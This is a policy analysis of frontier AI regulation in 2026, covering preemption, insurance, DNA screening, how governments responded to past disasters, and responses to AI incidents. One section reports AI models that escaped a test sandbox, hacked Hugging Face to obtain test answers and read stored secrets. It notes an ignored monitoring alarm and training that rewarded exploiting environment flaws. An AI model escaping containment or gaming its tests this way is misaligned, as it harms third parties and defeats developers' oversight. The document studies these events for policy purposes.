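Critics of AI regulation often argue that it entrenches large companies, which can afford lawyers and auditors. The bill's sponsors reply, in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte), that it concentrates on the largest developers. The sponsors are mostly right. If an audit programme cost $20 million a year, it would take about 6 percent of the AI budget of the smallest company that needed a yearly audit, and 0.6 percent of the budget of the smallest company that needed a licensed assessor. Six percent is noticeable but unlikely to keep out a well-funded newcomer.

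Entrenchment also doesn't necessarily increase danger. In most of the race models, having fewer competitors reduces racing, so a rule that kept some companies out might lower the risk of losing control of AI while raising prices for customers. But it could increase the risk from concentrated power, because fewer people would control the most capable systems.

The FRONTIER Act has already changed in response to the objection that a weak federal law could displace stronger state laws. Its predecessor, the Great American AI Act, was a discussion draft released by the same two sponsors on 4 June (DLA Piper, *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, 2026). It included a three-year freeze on state AI laws, and 203 state lawmakers signed a letter opposing the freeze (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project complained that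 it "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling" (Washington Examiner, *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*).

The July bill was narrower. It would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in just three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. The advocacy group Public Knowledge then supported it, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. But these three areas are the core of the existing state laws, and her office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names California's, New York's and Illinois's as the targets. The bill also gives companies a year to comply with the main federal duties but does not delay preemption, so for up to a year companies might have to follow neither the state rules nor the federal ones.

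*Congress moves at tech pace* also criticizes the July bill for dropping the June draft's strong protections for whistleblowers. California's protections would probably survive, because the bill overrides rules about reporting by developers, not by their employees. Workers in states without such protections would get none from the bill.

The November redraft would largely answer the objection with what its sponsor calls "floor preemption". The federal law would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in force. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) raises the problem of who decides which law is more protective. A state law might require reports within 24 hours but cover fewer kinds of incident than the federal law. Comparing the two laws duty by duty would keep the state's deadline, while comparing them as a whole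 might not.

Industry groups prefer a single national standard. In Semafor's *Debatable*, Nathan Leamer of the group Build American AI argues that about 1,200 state proposals and laws would overwhelm start-ups with conflicting rules. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimates that federal preemption would save the government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) points out that this estimate covers all state AI laws and rests on the association's own assumptions. The argument is weaker for catastrophic risk, because the three state laws share most of their wording and apply to a handful of companies. It would be stronger if many states added different duties on top of a federal floor.

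### Mandatory insurance

A law could require developers to insure against the harm their models might cause, instead of specifying safeguards. Insurers would inspect developers and charge riskier ones more, so developers would save money by being careful. This depends on liability law, since an insurer pays only for damage that its customer is responsible for. A Senate bill that John Thune and Amy Klobuchar are revising might strengthen liability law. WLRN relays a report that drafts of the bill would make AI companies legally responsible for mitigating their models' harms.

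American nuclear power has such a system under the Price-Anderson Act. Each plant carries about $500 million in private insurance. If an accident costs more, all reactor operators contribute, up to roughly $16 billion in total. This gives each operator a reason to care about the others' safety, and AI companies could form a similar shared pool.

But $16 billion is less than 2 percent of the $1 trillion that an epidemic with 100,000 deaths would cost, and the limit weakens the incentive. Suppose a model has a 0.1 percent chance each year of causing that epidemic, and the company is insured for $10 billion. The fair premium is $10 million a year, so a safeguard that halves the risk saves the company $5 million a year. It saves society $500 million a year. If the safeguard costs $50 million a year, the company won't buy it unless another rule requires it.

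The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed a partial remedy in which courts would award extra damages after smaller accidents that could easily have been catastrophes. Companies would then pay for the large risk while they still had the money. This would work only if such accidents happened first, and juries would have to estimate how close each one came to something worse.

Insurers also have no record of AI catastrophes to base prices on. They might guess, exclude the worst cases from their policies, or refuse to offer cover. If insurance were compulsory and nobody would sell it, the requirement would amount to a ban that no legislature had voted for. Insurance can't compensate anyone for an irreversible takeover, though inspections aimed at smaller accidents might still catch some of the same faults.

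### Screening DNA orders

A screening law would require sellers of synthetic DNA to compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. Its advantage against biological weapons is its wide reach, but it would not reduce the risk from loss of control or cyberattacks.

Voluntary screening has left large gaps. To test it in 2023, the researchers Edison, Toner and Esvelt used simple disguises to order fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 sent them. The fragments were harmless on their own. Inspectors could enforce a screening law the same way, by placing disguised orders and fining the companies that fill them. Few proposals for regulating AI models allow such a direct check of whether the safeguard works.

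To be effective, the law would have to let sellers compare records, since an attacker could split an order among several of them. It would also have to cover machines that make DNA in the buyer's own laboratory. The list and the software would need regular updates as AI gets better at disguising sequences. Foreign suppliers are harder to regulate. Congress could forbid American laboratories to buy from sellers that don't screen, but an attacker would ignore that rule, and customs officers would be unlikely to spot a vial of DNA in the post.

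## How governments changed rules after past disasters

Even if a licensing regime or a pause has no chance of passing this year, it could still become law after a disaster. The value of a weaker rule today therefore depends partly on what governments would do after a disaster and how soon. The main evidence comes from disasters in other industries.

### Why some disasters lead to laws

In a 1984 book about the US Congress, the political scientist John Kingdon described three "streams" that mostly run independently. They are the problems competing for lawmakers' attention, the proposals that experts and campaigners have worked out, and politics, such as the national mood and which party is in power. A law becomes possible when someone joins all three, and the opportunity usually passes quickly. A disaster can push a problem to the top of the agenda, but it doesn't produce a proposal or the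 votes to pass one. Kingdon's account therefore predicts new law after a disaster mainly where a proposal already exists and the people in power are open to it.

In *After Disaster*, Thomas Birkland, another political scientist, compared the politics that followed earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. He defines a potential "focusing event" as a sudden and fairly rare event that harms or threatens to harm a particular place or community, and that officials and the public learn about at the same time (quoted in DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, *During Disaster*, 2021). Under his theory, such events should attract the most attention and give governments a chance to learn what went wrong. The Exxon Valdez oil spill of 1989 fits well because it ended a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990.

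Birkland has since weakened the theory's claims. In the working paper *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* (Birkland, 2019), he argues that an event can break a deadlock or speed up a trend but guarantees nothing, because rival groups give it whatever meaning suits their goals. He also concedes that one can judge an event's power to focus attention only by what follows, which makes the theory hard to use for forecasting. Kingdon's theory has a similar weakness, because whenever a disaster changes nothing, a defender can say that political conditions weren't right.

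The historian Edward Balleisen gives a list of conditions that is easier to apply in advance. In *Trajectories of Crisis-Driven Regulatory Change* (2014), he expects significant rather than cosmetic change when a government has already worked on a reform that was blocked, the harm is severe, there are clear villains and victims, people feel that the same thing could happen to them, and similar events keep happening.

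### Mass shootings and state gun laws

Most research on this subject consists of case studies, but *The impact of mass shootings on gun policy* (Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin, 2020) covers enough events for statistical analysis. Its data include more than 20,000 gun bills from all 50 American states between 1989 and 2014, of which more than 3,000 became law. The study compared changes in legislation in states that had just had a mass shooting with changes in other states, a method called difference in differences.

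A mass shooting raised the number of gun bills introduced in the state where it happened by about 15 percent over the following year. Each death in a mass shooting had about 80 times the effect on bills of an ordinary gun homicide. This supports Birkland's view that a sudden, concentrated harm attracts far more attention than the same number of deaths spread out over time.

The number of enacted laws loosening gun restrictions roughly doubled in the year after a shooting where Republicans controlled the legislature, but the study found no significant effect on the number of laws enacted under Democratic control. It therefore provides no clear evidence that shootings made state gun laws stricter, even though they clearly made legislators more active. One explanation is that the two parties draw opposite lessons, since someone who thinks an armed bystander could have stopped the attacker will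 want more people to carry guns.

If a massacre changes opinion across the whole country, it affects the comparison states too, so the study would miss that part of its effect. The study also counts all laws equally, though one strict law could matter more than several minor ones that loosen restrictions.

Later work suggests that shootings rarely change legislators' positions. An analysis of votes on over 15,000 state gun bills from 2011 to 2022, described in ProMarket, found that few legislators broke with their party after a shooting. After the murder of 19 children and two teachers in Uvalde, Texas, in 2022, two Republican state representatives helped advance a bill to raise the minimum age for buying semi-automatic rifles, but the bill died. Poliquin was more hopeful about the longer run. He told UCLA Anderson Review that better-organised campaigners would have specific policies ready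 each time the issue returned to the news.

AI has not divided the American parties as neatly as guns have, and the FRONTIER Act has a sponsor from each. But an AI disaster could also lead to either stricter or looser rules. After a large cyberattack, for example, Congress might tighten access to capable models, or it might remove restrictions so that defenders could get them sooner.

### Nine responses compared

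| Disaster and country responding | Harm | Time to the main response | Proposal ready? | Strength | Durability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thalidomide, US | Over 10,000 birth defects worldwide, 17 of them in the US | Under 3 months from US press coverage | Yes | High | Still in force |
| Three Mile Island, US | No detectable health effects | Months to years | Partly | High | Mostly lasting |
| Chernobyl, Italy | About 30 early deaths, more from cancer | 18 months to a referendum | No, but closure needed little drafting | High | Nearly 40 years |
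| Fukushima, Germany | Over 100,000 people evacuated in Japan | 4 months | Yes | High | Last reactors closed in 2023 |
| Fukushima, Japan | As above | 18 months to a new regulator | Partly | High on safety, low on phase-out | Regulator kept, phase-out dropped |
| Fukushima, UK | As above | No major change | No | Low | Not applicable |
| Financial crisis, US | Worst recession since the 1930s | 22 months | Partly | High | Partly weakened after 8 years |
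| Boeing 737 MAX, US | 346 deaths | 3 days to grounding, 21 months to a law | No | Moderate | One deadline relaxed after 2 years |
| COVID-19, US biosafety rules | Over 7 million recorded deaths worldwide | No general law within 5 years | Several proposals | Low | Main policy replaced before it began |

The ratings of strength are rough judgements. The size of the harm is a poor guide to how much governments change the rules, since the accident with no detectable health effects led to sweeping changes, while the disaster that killed millions led to few.

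### Bills that were already waiting

Thalidomide was a sedative that doctors in many countries gave to pregnant women for morning sickness. It caused severe birth defects, most visibly missing or shortened limbs. It never went on general sale in the United States, because Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), refused to approve it without better safety data. But the manufacturer had already given 2.5 million tablets to more than 1,200 doctors for trials, who passed them on to about 20,000 patients, according to *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*.

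Senator Estes Kefauver had been holding hearings on the drug industry since 1959, mainly about prices and advertising, and his bill was losing momentum. In July 1962 he alerted the press to thalidomide. Both houses of Congress passed a revised bill unanimously on 2 October, and President Kennedy signed it eight days later (FDA, *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development*). The law required companies to prove that a new drug worked and wait for the FDA's approval before selling it, whereas previously they could sell it if the agency failed to object in time.

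Congress passed an altered version of the bill it had been ignoring. *Orphans in the Market* notes that most of the provisions meant to increase price competition had been removed by October. The FDA had drafted new provisions on safety. The earlier work provided a sponsor, three years of hearings and a text to amend. After the law passed, approvals of new drugs fell from an average of 46.2 a year to 15.7 in the following decade. The law may not explain the whole fall, but if some of the missing drugs would have saved lives, those losses offset some of the law's benefits.

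Something similar had happened in 1937, when a poorly tested medicine killed more than 100 Americans. According to *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981), legislators had by then settled most of their arguments over a new drug law, but the bill had stalled. The deaths hastened its passage in 1938, though Congress might eventually have passed it without them.

Several AI bills now exist, so Congress would probably have one ready to pass after a disaster. But it would not necessarily pass a bill that addresses the danger. After an AI-assisted epidemic, for example, it could pass a bill about incident reporting because that bill was already written.

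### Regulators that already had the power to act

The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979 exposed people nearby to less radiation, on average, than a chest X-ray. It still led to new requirements for plant design, operator training and emergency drills, and to at least two resident inspectors at every plant, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*. The commission is describing its own reforms, but a critic quoted in The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* also admitted that things had changed. The article cites a 1995 study that found nuclear plants became "substantially less profitable" under the new rules.

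The commission could move quickly because it already licensed every plant and had begun its resident inspector programme in 1977. No American agency has comparable authority over frontier AI, so a similar near miss in AI might produce a weaker response, even if the public were just as frightened.

A regulator won't necessarily act on a warning. On 29 October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia, killing 189 people, after faulty sensor data led an automatic system to push its nose down. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) told pilots how to respond but let the plane keep flying. The agency estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. On 10 March 2019 a second plane crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157. China grounded the model the next day, and the FAA followed two days later.

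In December 2020 Congress passed a law requiring manufacturers to disclose more about safety-critical systems and giving the FAA more control over company employees who certify aircraft on its behalf. Weeks before the first 737 MAX crash, Congress had done the opposite by making it easier for manufacturers to do certification work themselves. The 2020 law also barred the FAA from approving, after December 2022, new aircraft without modern systems for alerting the crew. When that deadline arrived, Congress exempted two further versions of the 737 MAX on condition that Boeing made other safety improvements.

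### The same accident seen from different countries

After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, Italians voted against nuclear power in a referendum, and the country closed its plants. Finland and the Netherlands shelved plans for new plants, according to Business Standard's *Why countries are embracing nuclear power again, decades after Chernobyl*. France continued with nuclear power. In September 2026, Italy's Senate gave final approval to a law preparing for a return to nuclear power, according to nuclear-news' *40 years after Chernobyl, Italy greenlights a return to nuclear energy* (2026).

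Fukushima, where an earthquake and tsunami caused three meltdowns in March 2011, is the better comparison because researchers have studied the responses side by side. Safety requirements generally rose, but countries differed widely on whether to keep nuclear power, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (2019). Saraç-Lesavre and Schmid (2021), in *“Worst Cases” Reimagined in a Post-COVID Context*, argue that the American industry took control of the safety debate by offering technical fixes, while France reorganised its institutions and the European Union debated at length what nuclear safety meant.

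*Climate policies after Fukushima* (Skea, Lechtenböhmer and Asuka, 2013) compares Germany, Britain and Japan. Germany had passed a law to phase out nuclear power in 2002, but its government extended the plants' lives five months before the Fukushima accident, against public opinion. With elections close, Chancellor Angela Merkel suspended operations at eight of the oldest plants within about a week of the accident. By July 2011 parliament had set closing dates for all 17. Germans had also come to believe they could manage without nuclear power. In 1991, 60 percent expected it to be a major energy source in 30 years, but by 2004 only 26 percent did.

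Britain commissioned a technical review, which concluded that a comparable earthquake and tsunami were far beyond anything the country should expect. The government made small changes and continued to plan new reactors. American officials could react similarly to an AI disaster in China by attributing it to Chinese carelessness.

After the Fukushima accident, Japan replaced its nuclear regulator, which had belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. It also announced a plan to end nuclear generation in the 2030s, but the cabinet never fully approved it and a later government dropped it. In 2026 Fukushima's operator restarted a reactor at another plant (Paraskova, *Japan’s Nuclear Revival Hits a Snag as TEPCO Delays Reactor Restart*, 2026). That July the government set its first targets since the accident for replacing old reactors (nuclear-news, *Japan aims to increase its reliance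 on nuclear power, but headwinds remain*, 2026). The new regulator has outlasted the phase-out plan. This is only one case, but institutions with staff and legal duties may be harder to abandon than targets for the distant future.

### The financial crisis and the cost of delay

Within three weeks of the collapse of the investment bank Lehman Brothers in September 2008, Congress approved $700 billion to rescue the financial system. The Dodd-Frank Act, which was meant to prevent another crisis, took 22 months. President Obama signed it in July 2010, when Democrats controlled both houses of Congress. Some parts of the act predated the collapse, including the idea of a consumer finance agency, which the law professor Elizabeth Warren had proposed in 2007.

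Regulators then had to write hundreds of detailed rules under the act. They did not finish the Volcker rule, which limits banks' trading on their own account, until December 2013, more than five years after Lehman's collapse. In his slides, Balleisen uses the response to this crisis as his example of a process that often takes a decade or more.

Financial laws passed after crises tend to have more regulatory impact than other financial laws. *The Crisis-Driven Politics of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation* attributes this partly to heavy press coverage, which gives legislators a reason to make large changes. But attention fades, and the affected companies keep lobbying. In 2018 Congress raised the asset threshold at which banks automatically face the strictest supervision from $50 billion to $250 billion. Silicon Valley Bank, with about $209 billion, failed in March 2023. Whether the original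 rule would have saved it is disputed.

### A pandemic that changed few biosafety rules

COVID-19 received far more attention from Congress and the news media than earlier outbreaks such as SARS and Ebola. DeLeo and colleagues counted 11 federal laws responding to it by the autumn of 2020, including one worth $2 trillion. The laws paid for relief, testing and treatment, or made existing programmes more flexible, but none changed policy to prevent a similar crisis. They note that the pandemic was neither sudden nor confined to one place, that officials knew about it before the public, and that it disrupted the work of Congress.

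Their study ended too early to cover the longer-term response, but biosafety rules changed little afterwards. In the five years after the pandemic began, Congress did not create a general licensing system for experiments that could make viruses more dangerous. The White House issued a stricter policy for federally funded research in 2024. In May 2025, the day before the policy was due to take effect, President Trump ordered officials to replace it and paused funding for some dangerous experiments in the meantime.

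One likely reason is that nobody has established where the virus came from. The pandemic is strong evidence about laboratory safety only if the virus escaped from a laboratory rather than spreading naturally from animals. After an AI-assisted epidemic, investigators might similarly never find the attacker, let alone the attacker's conversations with a model, and governments are unlikely to pass an AI law in response to a disaster that nobody can trace to AI.

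### How to estimate a response

The cases suggest separately estimating the chance that rules tighten at all, how much they tighten, how long the changes take to come into effect, and how much lawmakers later weaken them. The gun study suggests also estimating the chance that rules loosen instead.

A forecaster can estimate the chance of tightening by listing comparable shocks, counting how many led to a stricter law within, say, three years, and adjusting for the conditions that seem to matter. A ready bill, a sympathetic majority and an obvious cause should raise the estimate, but the number of bills introduced should hardly affect it. The strength of the rules has to be judged against a particular pathway to harm. Estimates of the delay should include the time regulators need to write rules and hire staff.

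In an invented example, a shock has just happened, and the remaining risk of catastrophe is 3 percent over the next ten years, spread evenly. A new law would cut the yearly risk by 40 percent while it is at full strength. Each row of the table adds an assumption to those in the rows above.

| Assumption | Expected reduction (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The law is certain, immediate and permanent | 1.20 |
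| It has only a 50 percent chance of passing | 0.60 |
| It takes effect after two years | 0.48 |
| It loses half its strength after four years in force | 0.36 |
| There is a 10 percent chance of a looser law instead, which raises the risk by 20 percent from the third year | 0.31 |
| 60 percent of the danger falls in the first two years | 0.16 |

Someone who assumes that governments would act after a disaster is using only the first row. With these numbers, that overstates the benefit about fourfold before the last row is applied, and almost eightfold after. Anyone making a forecast today would also have to multiply the result by the chance that such a shock happens.

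The estimates depend on one another. A worse disaster makes a strong law more likely, but it may also mean that much of the harm has already happened. A law passed in a hurry comes sooner but may contain more mistakes for later lawmakers to correct.

### The shocks that nobody remembers

Scholars commonly say that regulation follows tragedy, as Carpenter and Sin observe in *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007). Readers can easily overestimate how often this happens, because people write histories of the disasters that led to famous laws. Suppose that 20 of 100 disasters led to a strong law, and that historians wrote about all 20 but only 10 of the other 80. A reader of those histories would conclude that two thirds of disasters lead to strong laws, when the true figure is one fifth.

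*Policy Shock*, a volume of case studies on oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crises, can help estimate the form and speed of a regulatory response to disaster, but not its probability. In the final chapter, *Recalibrating risk* (2017), Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues explain that they mostly chose cases in which some regulatory change had followed, because they wanted to know how it happened. They suggest that Hurricanes Katrina and Sandy may not have led to significant change. They also mention the American programme against acid rain, which Congress created in 1990 without a preceding crisis.

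The nine responses in the table above have the same problem, since most of them are famous. The gun study largely avoids it by starting from the shootings and then looking for laws. An equivalent for AI would start with a list of all technological accidents above a certain size, compiled by someone who didn't know what governments did next.

### Whether there would be a second attempt

In every case here, governments were still able to respond after the disaster. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Existential Risks* (2002) that trial and error cannot work against a disaster from which nobody recovers. Yudkowsky applied this argument to AI in *AGI Ruin* (2022). Engineers usually make a technology safe by studying its failures, but in his view the first failure to control a sufficiently capable AI would leave no chance to learn from it.

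The usual reply is that smaller failures will come first, as the AI incidents of 2026 may show. Two past cases support this reply by showing that a society can learn from a near miss or from another country's disaster. The accident at Three Mile Island changed the nuclear industry without killing anyone, and most of the thalidomide harm that led Congress to act had happened abroad.

But a warning helps only if its lesson still applies to the next system. Engineers could correct the 737 MAX because the second plane had the same fault as the first. Containment that works on today's AI agents may not hold more capable ones. People also need time to act on a warning, and only 132 days separated the two 737 MAX crashes.

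New laws in particular could come too late. In Gan's main scenario, most of the danger falls within about three months. After the thalidomide story broke, Congress took almost that long to pass a law, even though work on the bill had begun three years earlier, and most of the other laws took well over a year. If AI develops that fast, only powers that officials already hold could make much difference. The FAA grounded the 737 MAX three days after the second crash, and Merkel stopped eight reactors in about a week. However, officials would have to use such powers in response to a warning, which the FAA failed to do after the first crash.

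## How governments responded to the AI incidents of 2026

Several AI incidents in 2026 alarmed governments without injuring anyone. They offer more direct evidence of how Washington and Brussels would respond to an AI disaster than nuclear or aviation accidents do, because they involve the same officials and technology. In the best-known incident, models that OpenAI was testing hacked Hugging Face in July.

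### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, so it had turned off safeguards that would normally make them refuse. The models were supposed to stay in a closed environment without direct internet access. According to *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* by Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, the models began breaking out around 9 July. They inferred that Hugging Face might have the answers to the test, and broke into its systems between 11 and 13 July to get them. No person picked the target or directed the attack.

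Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and told the police. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) came out on 16 July, before the company knew whose model was responsible. OpenAI found evidence of the escape only on 18 or 19 July, more than a week after it began. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that its models had carried out the attack, and a week later it added that the models had also got into four accounts on other services.

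The harm was far below any threshold for a catastrophe. The agents ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private collections of code, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), which summarises OpenAI's technical report of 26 August. They also read 956 stored secrets, such as credentials, inside OpenAI. Hugging Face found no tampering with the models that the public downloads.

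OpenAI had missed earlier signs. Around the end of May, staff saw agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, but the staff on duty let the test continue. OpenAI also found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting flaws in their environment when the proper tools weren't working.

### A warning or hype?

Covino and colleagues call the incident a "clear warning shot" because it was the first known case of an AI system choosing a target and attacking it from start to finish against its developer's intentions. They expect worse incidents as models become more capable. Kahn and Forlini (2026) write in *OpenAI’s rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* that some security experts had said for years that politicians would act only after a "Three Mile Island for AI".

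The legal scholar Kate Klonick thinks this reading leads regulators to the wrong fixes. *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* (Klonick, 2026) argues that OpenAI presented a failure of its own controls as proof of how powerful its models are, which also served as advertising before a planned sale of shares. A kill switch addresses a machine that is too powerful, but Klonick thinks the evidence points to an ordinary company that cut corners, which calls for incident reporting, audits of testing practices, liability and security standards. A poor choice could also last a long time, since rules are hard to replace once companies have adapted to them, and Klonick gives the example of cookie notices on websites.

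OpenAI's August report, published after Klonick wrote, supports part of each view. The ignored alarm looks like ordinary carelessness. But the models found a previously unknown software flaw, and a company that trains its models to get around obstacles has a problem that better security won't fully solve. The two sides also disagree less in practice than it seems, because Covino and colleagues recommend incident reporting and closer oversight of internal models too.

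Klonick is most convincing about the kill switch. OpenAI didn't know that it needed to stop its models, and nothing in the public accounts suggests that it lacked the means to. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the AI Kill Switch Act might not have applied anyway. The bill covers systems that a company offers to others, and incidents outside structured testing, but one of OpenAI's two models was unreleased and the breach began in a test.

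The incident also gave people an argument for loosening restrictions. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, the models' safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish defenders from attackers. The company used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, instead. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Fortune that defenders need models without such limits. Kahn and Forlini report that Robert Trager of the University of Oxford expects governments to restrict open models instead. State legislatures also drew opposite lessons from mass shootings.

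### The American response

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, and Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act. The incident cannot have prompted most of the FRONTIER Act, because its sponsors had released the draft it was based on on 4 June (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

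On 28 July, 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies, including Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in Willison, 2026). Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a situation much like the one in the race models, in which each company sees a possible need to slow down but would lose too much by doing so alone.

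On 31 July, the Republican chairman and the senior Democrat of a congressional subcommittee wrote to OpenAI to request a briefing and ask why it had failed to notice the attack in real time (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, 2026). The same day, Public Citizen's *An Open Letter to Members of the United States Congress* (2026), signed by more than 40 groups, called for an investigation and binding safeguards. At least a dozen of those groups campaign mainly on climate, energy or pollution, which suggests that anger at data centres was already contributing to the campaign for AI safety laws.

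State officials could act without Congress. Axios reports that by late August, Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed OpenAI, and other attorneys general had told the company to preserve documents. California was also investigating.

In September, Pachocki called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules, according to *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026). WLRN reported that an Anthropic researcher had resigned, writing that AI could "kill us all in a decade". On 12 September Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI agreed with him. The next day, however, House Speaker Mike Johnson said that Congress couldn't rush AI legislation, and on 14 September President Trump called the claim that AI would take over and destroy the world a "hoax". Two days later Trahan and Representative Don Beyer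 led members of both parties in urging House leaders to act immediately, but the House was about to recess until after the elections.

Trump preferred an agreement with the companies. He and six technology leaders signed the White House Accord on 29 September, and he praised their "self-policing" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). According to the accord, it may make sense to turn its steps into law over time, and legislators can work from a text that the president has already signed.

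On 4 October Trump announced a task force called the "Super Intelligence Force", under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It has 120 days to report, until about the start of February. Its charter reportedly covers both the dangers of excessive regulation and whether AI companies should have a legal duty to tell the government about security breaches (Hindustan Times, *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*). Clayton told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high" (quoted in AFP, *Trump names national intelligence chief*, 2026).

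On 3 November Democrats won both houses of Congress.

| Type of response to 5 December | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Public statements | Many | Employees' statement, letters to Congress and OpenAI, Amodei's essay |
| Federal bills announced or introduced | At least 4 | FRONTIER Act, AI Kill Switch Act, Stop Rogue AI Act, Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act |
| Voluntary agreements with the president | 1 | White House Accord |
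| Federal frontier safety laws enacted | 0 | None |

Although the response was huge in volume, it had created no new federal duties for developers after four and a half months. Illinois enacted its frontier law in July, but legislators had almost certainly settled the text before the incident became public.

### The pending bills in December

The FRONTIER Act has not yet had a floor vote. Obernolte had hoped for a hearing in November and a combined AI package ready for the floor in December, according to Saxena. Instead, Trahan began rewriting the bill. She published a summary on 19 November but had not released the full text ten days later, Broadband Breakfast reports. Obernolte had not agreed to her changes, according to Lau and colleagues, and she may go ahead without him.

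The AI Kill Switch Act was still in the Homeland Security Committee in late November. Lieu wants a vote before the current Congress ends on 3 January. Any bill that hasn't passed by then lapses, and its sponsors have to introduce it again.

The next Congress will be more favourable. Democrats will have at least 259 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of 100 in the Senate, and Lieu will join the House leadership. More than two dozen House members from both parties have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to help write bills and advise Congress quickly when AI systems malfunction.

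But most Senate bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster, so Democrats would need at least four Republicans. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each house, which would require about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate if everyone voted. A frontier AI law before 2029 therefore probably needs either Trump's signature or many Republican votes to override his veto.

AP reported on 4 December that Democrats also hadn't agreed on which ideas would go into a final bill, whether the bill should override state laws, or whether the Senate should create a new AI committee. In the House, some incoming committee leaders oppose a special AI panel because it would take work away from their committees.

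Disclosure, incident reporting and outside audits have the best prospects of being adopted. Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, told Saxena's outlet that both large developers and safety advocates already support disclosure and audits. The accord also calls for audits, and the president's task force is considering mandatory reporting. Neither licensing nor a limit on the speed of development has comparable support from the White House.

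Owen Daniels, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, suggested to AP that Democrats look for common ground with the White House's March 2026 legislative framework. According to AP, the framework's goals include protecting children, holding down electricity prices and preventing censorship. A compromise built on those goals could pass without reducing catastrophic risk.

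States may move faster. Democrats gained full control of six more state governments in November, so the baseline for the next few years should include some chance of more state laws on frontier AI.

### The European response

European institutions said little in public at first. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, complained that Europe's response had been "silence", according to Soares. The Commission gained the power to fine model developers on 2 August, 12 days after OpenAI's announcement, but legislators had set that date years earlier.

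The Commission then used existing law. It first requested information and later reportedly prepared formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic. Critics in the European Parliament focused on the law's limits, and four members disputed the Commission's view that it can act on incidents that begin in testing.

The Act needs an amendment if the members are right, but not if the Commission is. The Commission therefore has little reason to propose one while it is trying to enforce the present text. The extra staff it has requested for the AI Office would strengthen enforcement without changing anyone's duties under the Act.

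American pressure may also discourage Brussels from using its powers fully. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine against Google under a different law, Trump warned that the EU would pay "a very big price", Soares reports. SaferAI's Chloé Touzet thinks the first three to six months of enforcement will set the tone for years. If she is right, any formal proceedings will matter more than the early silence.

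### Using an existing law and passing a new one

The Commission sent its first formal requests 34 days after OpenAI's announcement, and Alabama issued its subpoena at about the same time. The US government had acted faster in June, when it issued an export-control order against Anthropic. According to Kahn and Forlini, the order followed Amazon's discovery of a way around the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable model. In each case, officials used existing powers. Congress would have had to create new ones, and it spent much of the autumn away from Washington because of the elections.

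Europe's response looks quick in this comparison only because legislators had written the law before the incident. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, more than five years before it could enforce the rules for general-purpose models. An American law passed in 2027 would give the United States the same advantage in a later emergency, provided that the agency enforcing it had staff by then.

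An existing law also limits officials to the problems its writers foresaw. Much of the European argument since July has been about whether a model that escapes from a test counts as being on the market. A new American law could settle that question in a sentence, because its writers now know about the problem.

### What else could explain the movement

The Trump administration had begun to change its position on AI safety before July. In April, Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed the intelligence agencies with its ability to find security flaws, and the administration's tone shifted soon afterwards, the news site NOTUS reported on 2 June. Officials spent weeks negotiating an executive order on testing such models. Trump postponed it in May after last-minute lobbying by David Sacks, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, according to Fortune (2026). He signed an order in June.

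Even the idea behind the accord may predate the incident. According to Kahn and Forlini, Bloomberg reported the week before OpenAI's announcement that the White House was reviewing a plan for the AI industry to regulate itself, modelled on the body that oversees American stockbrokers.

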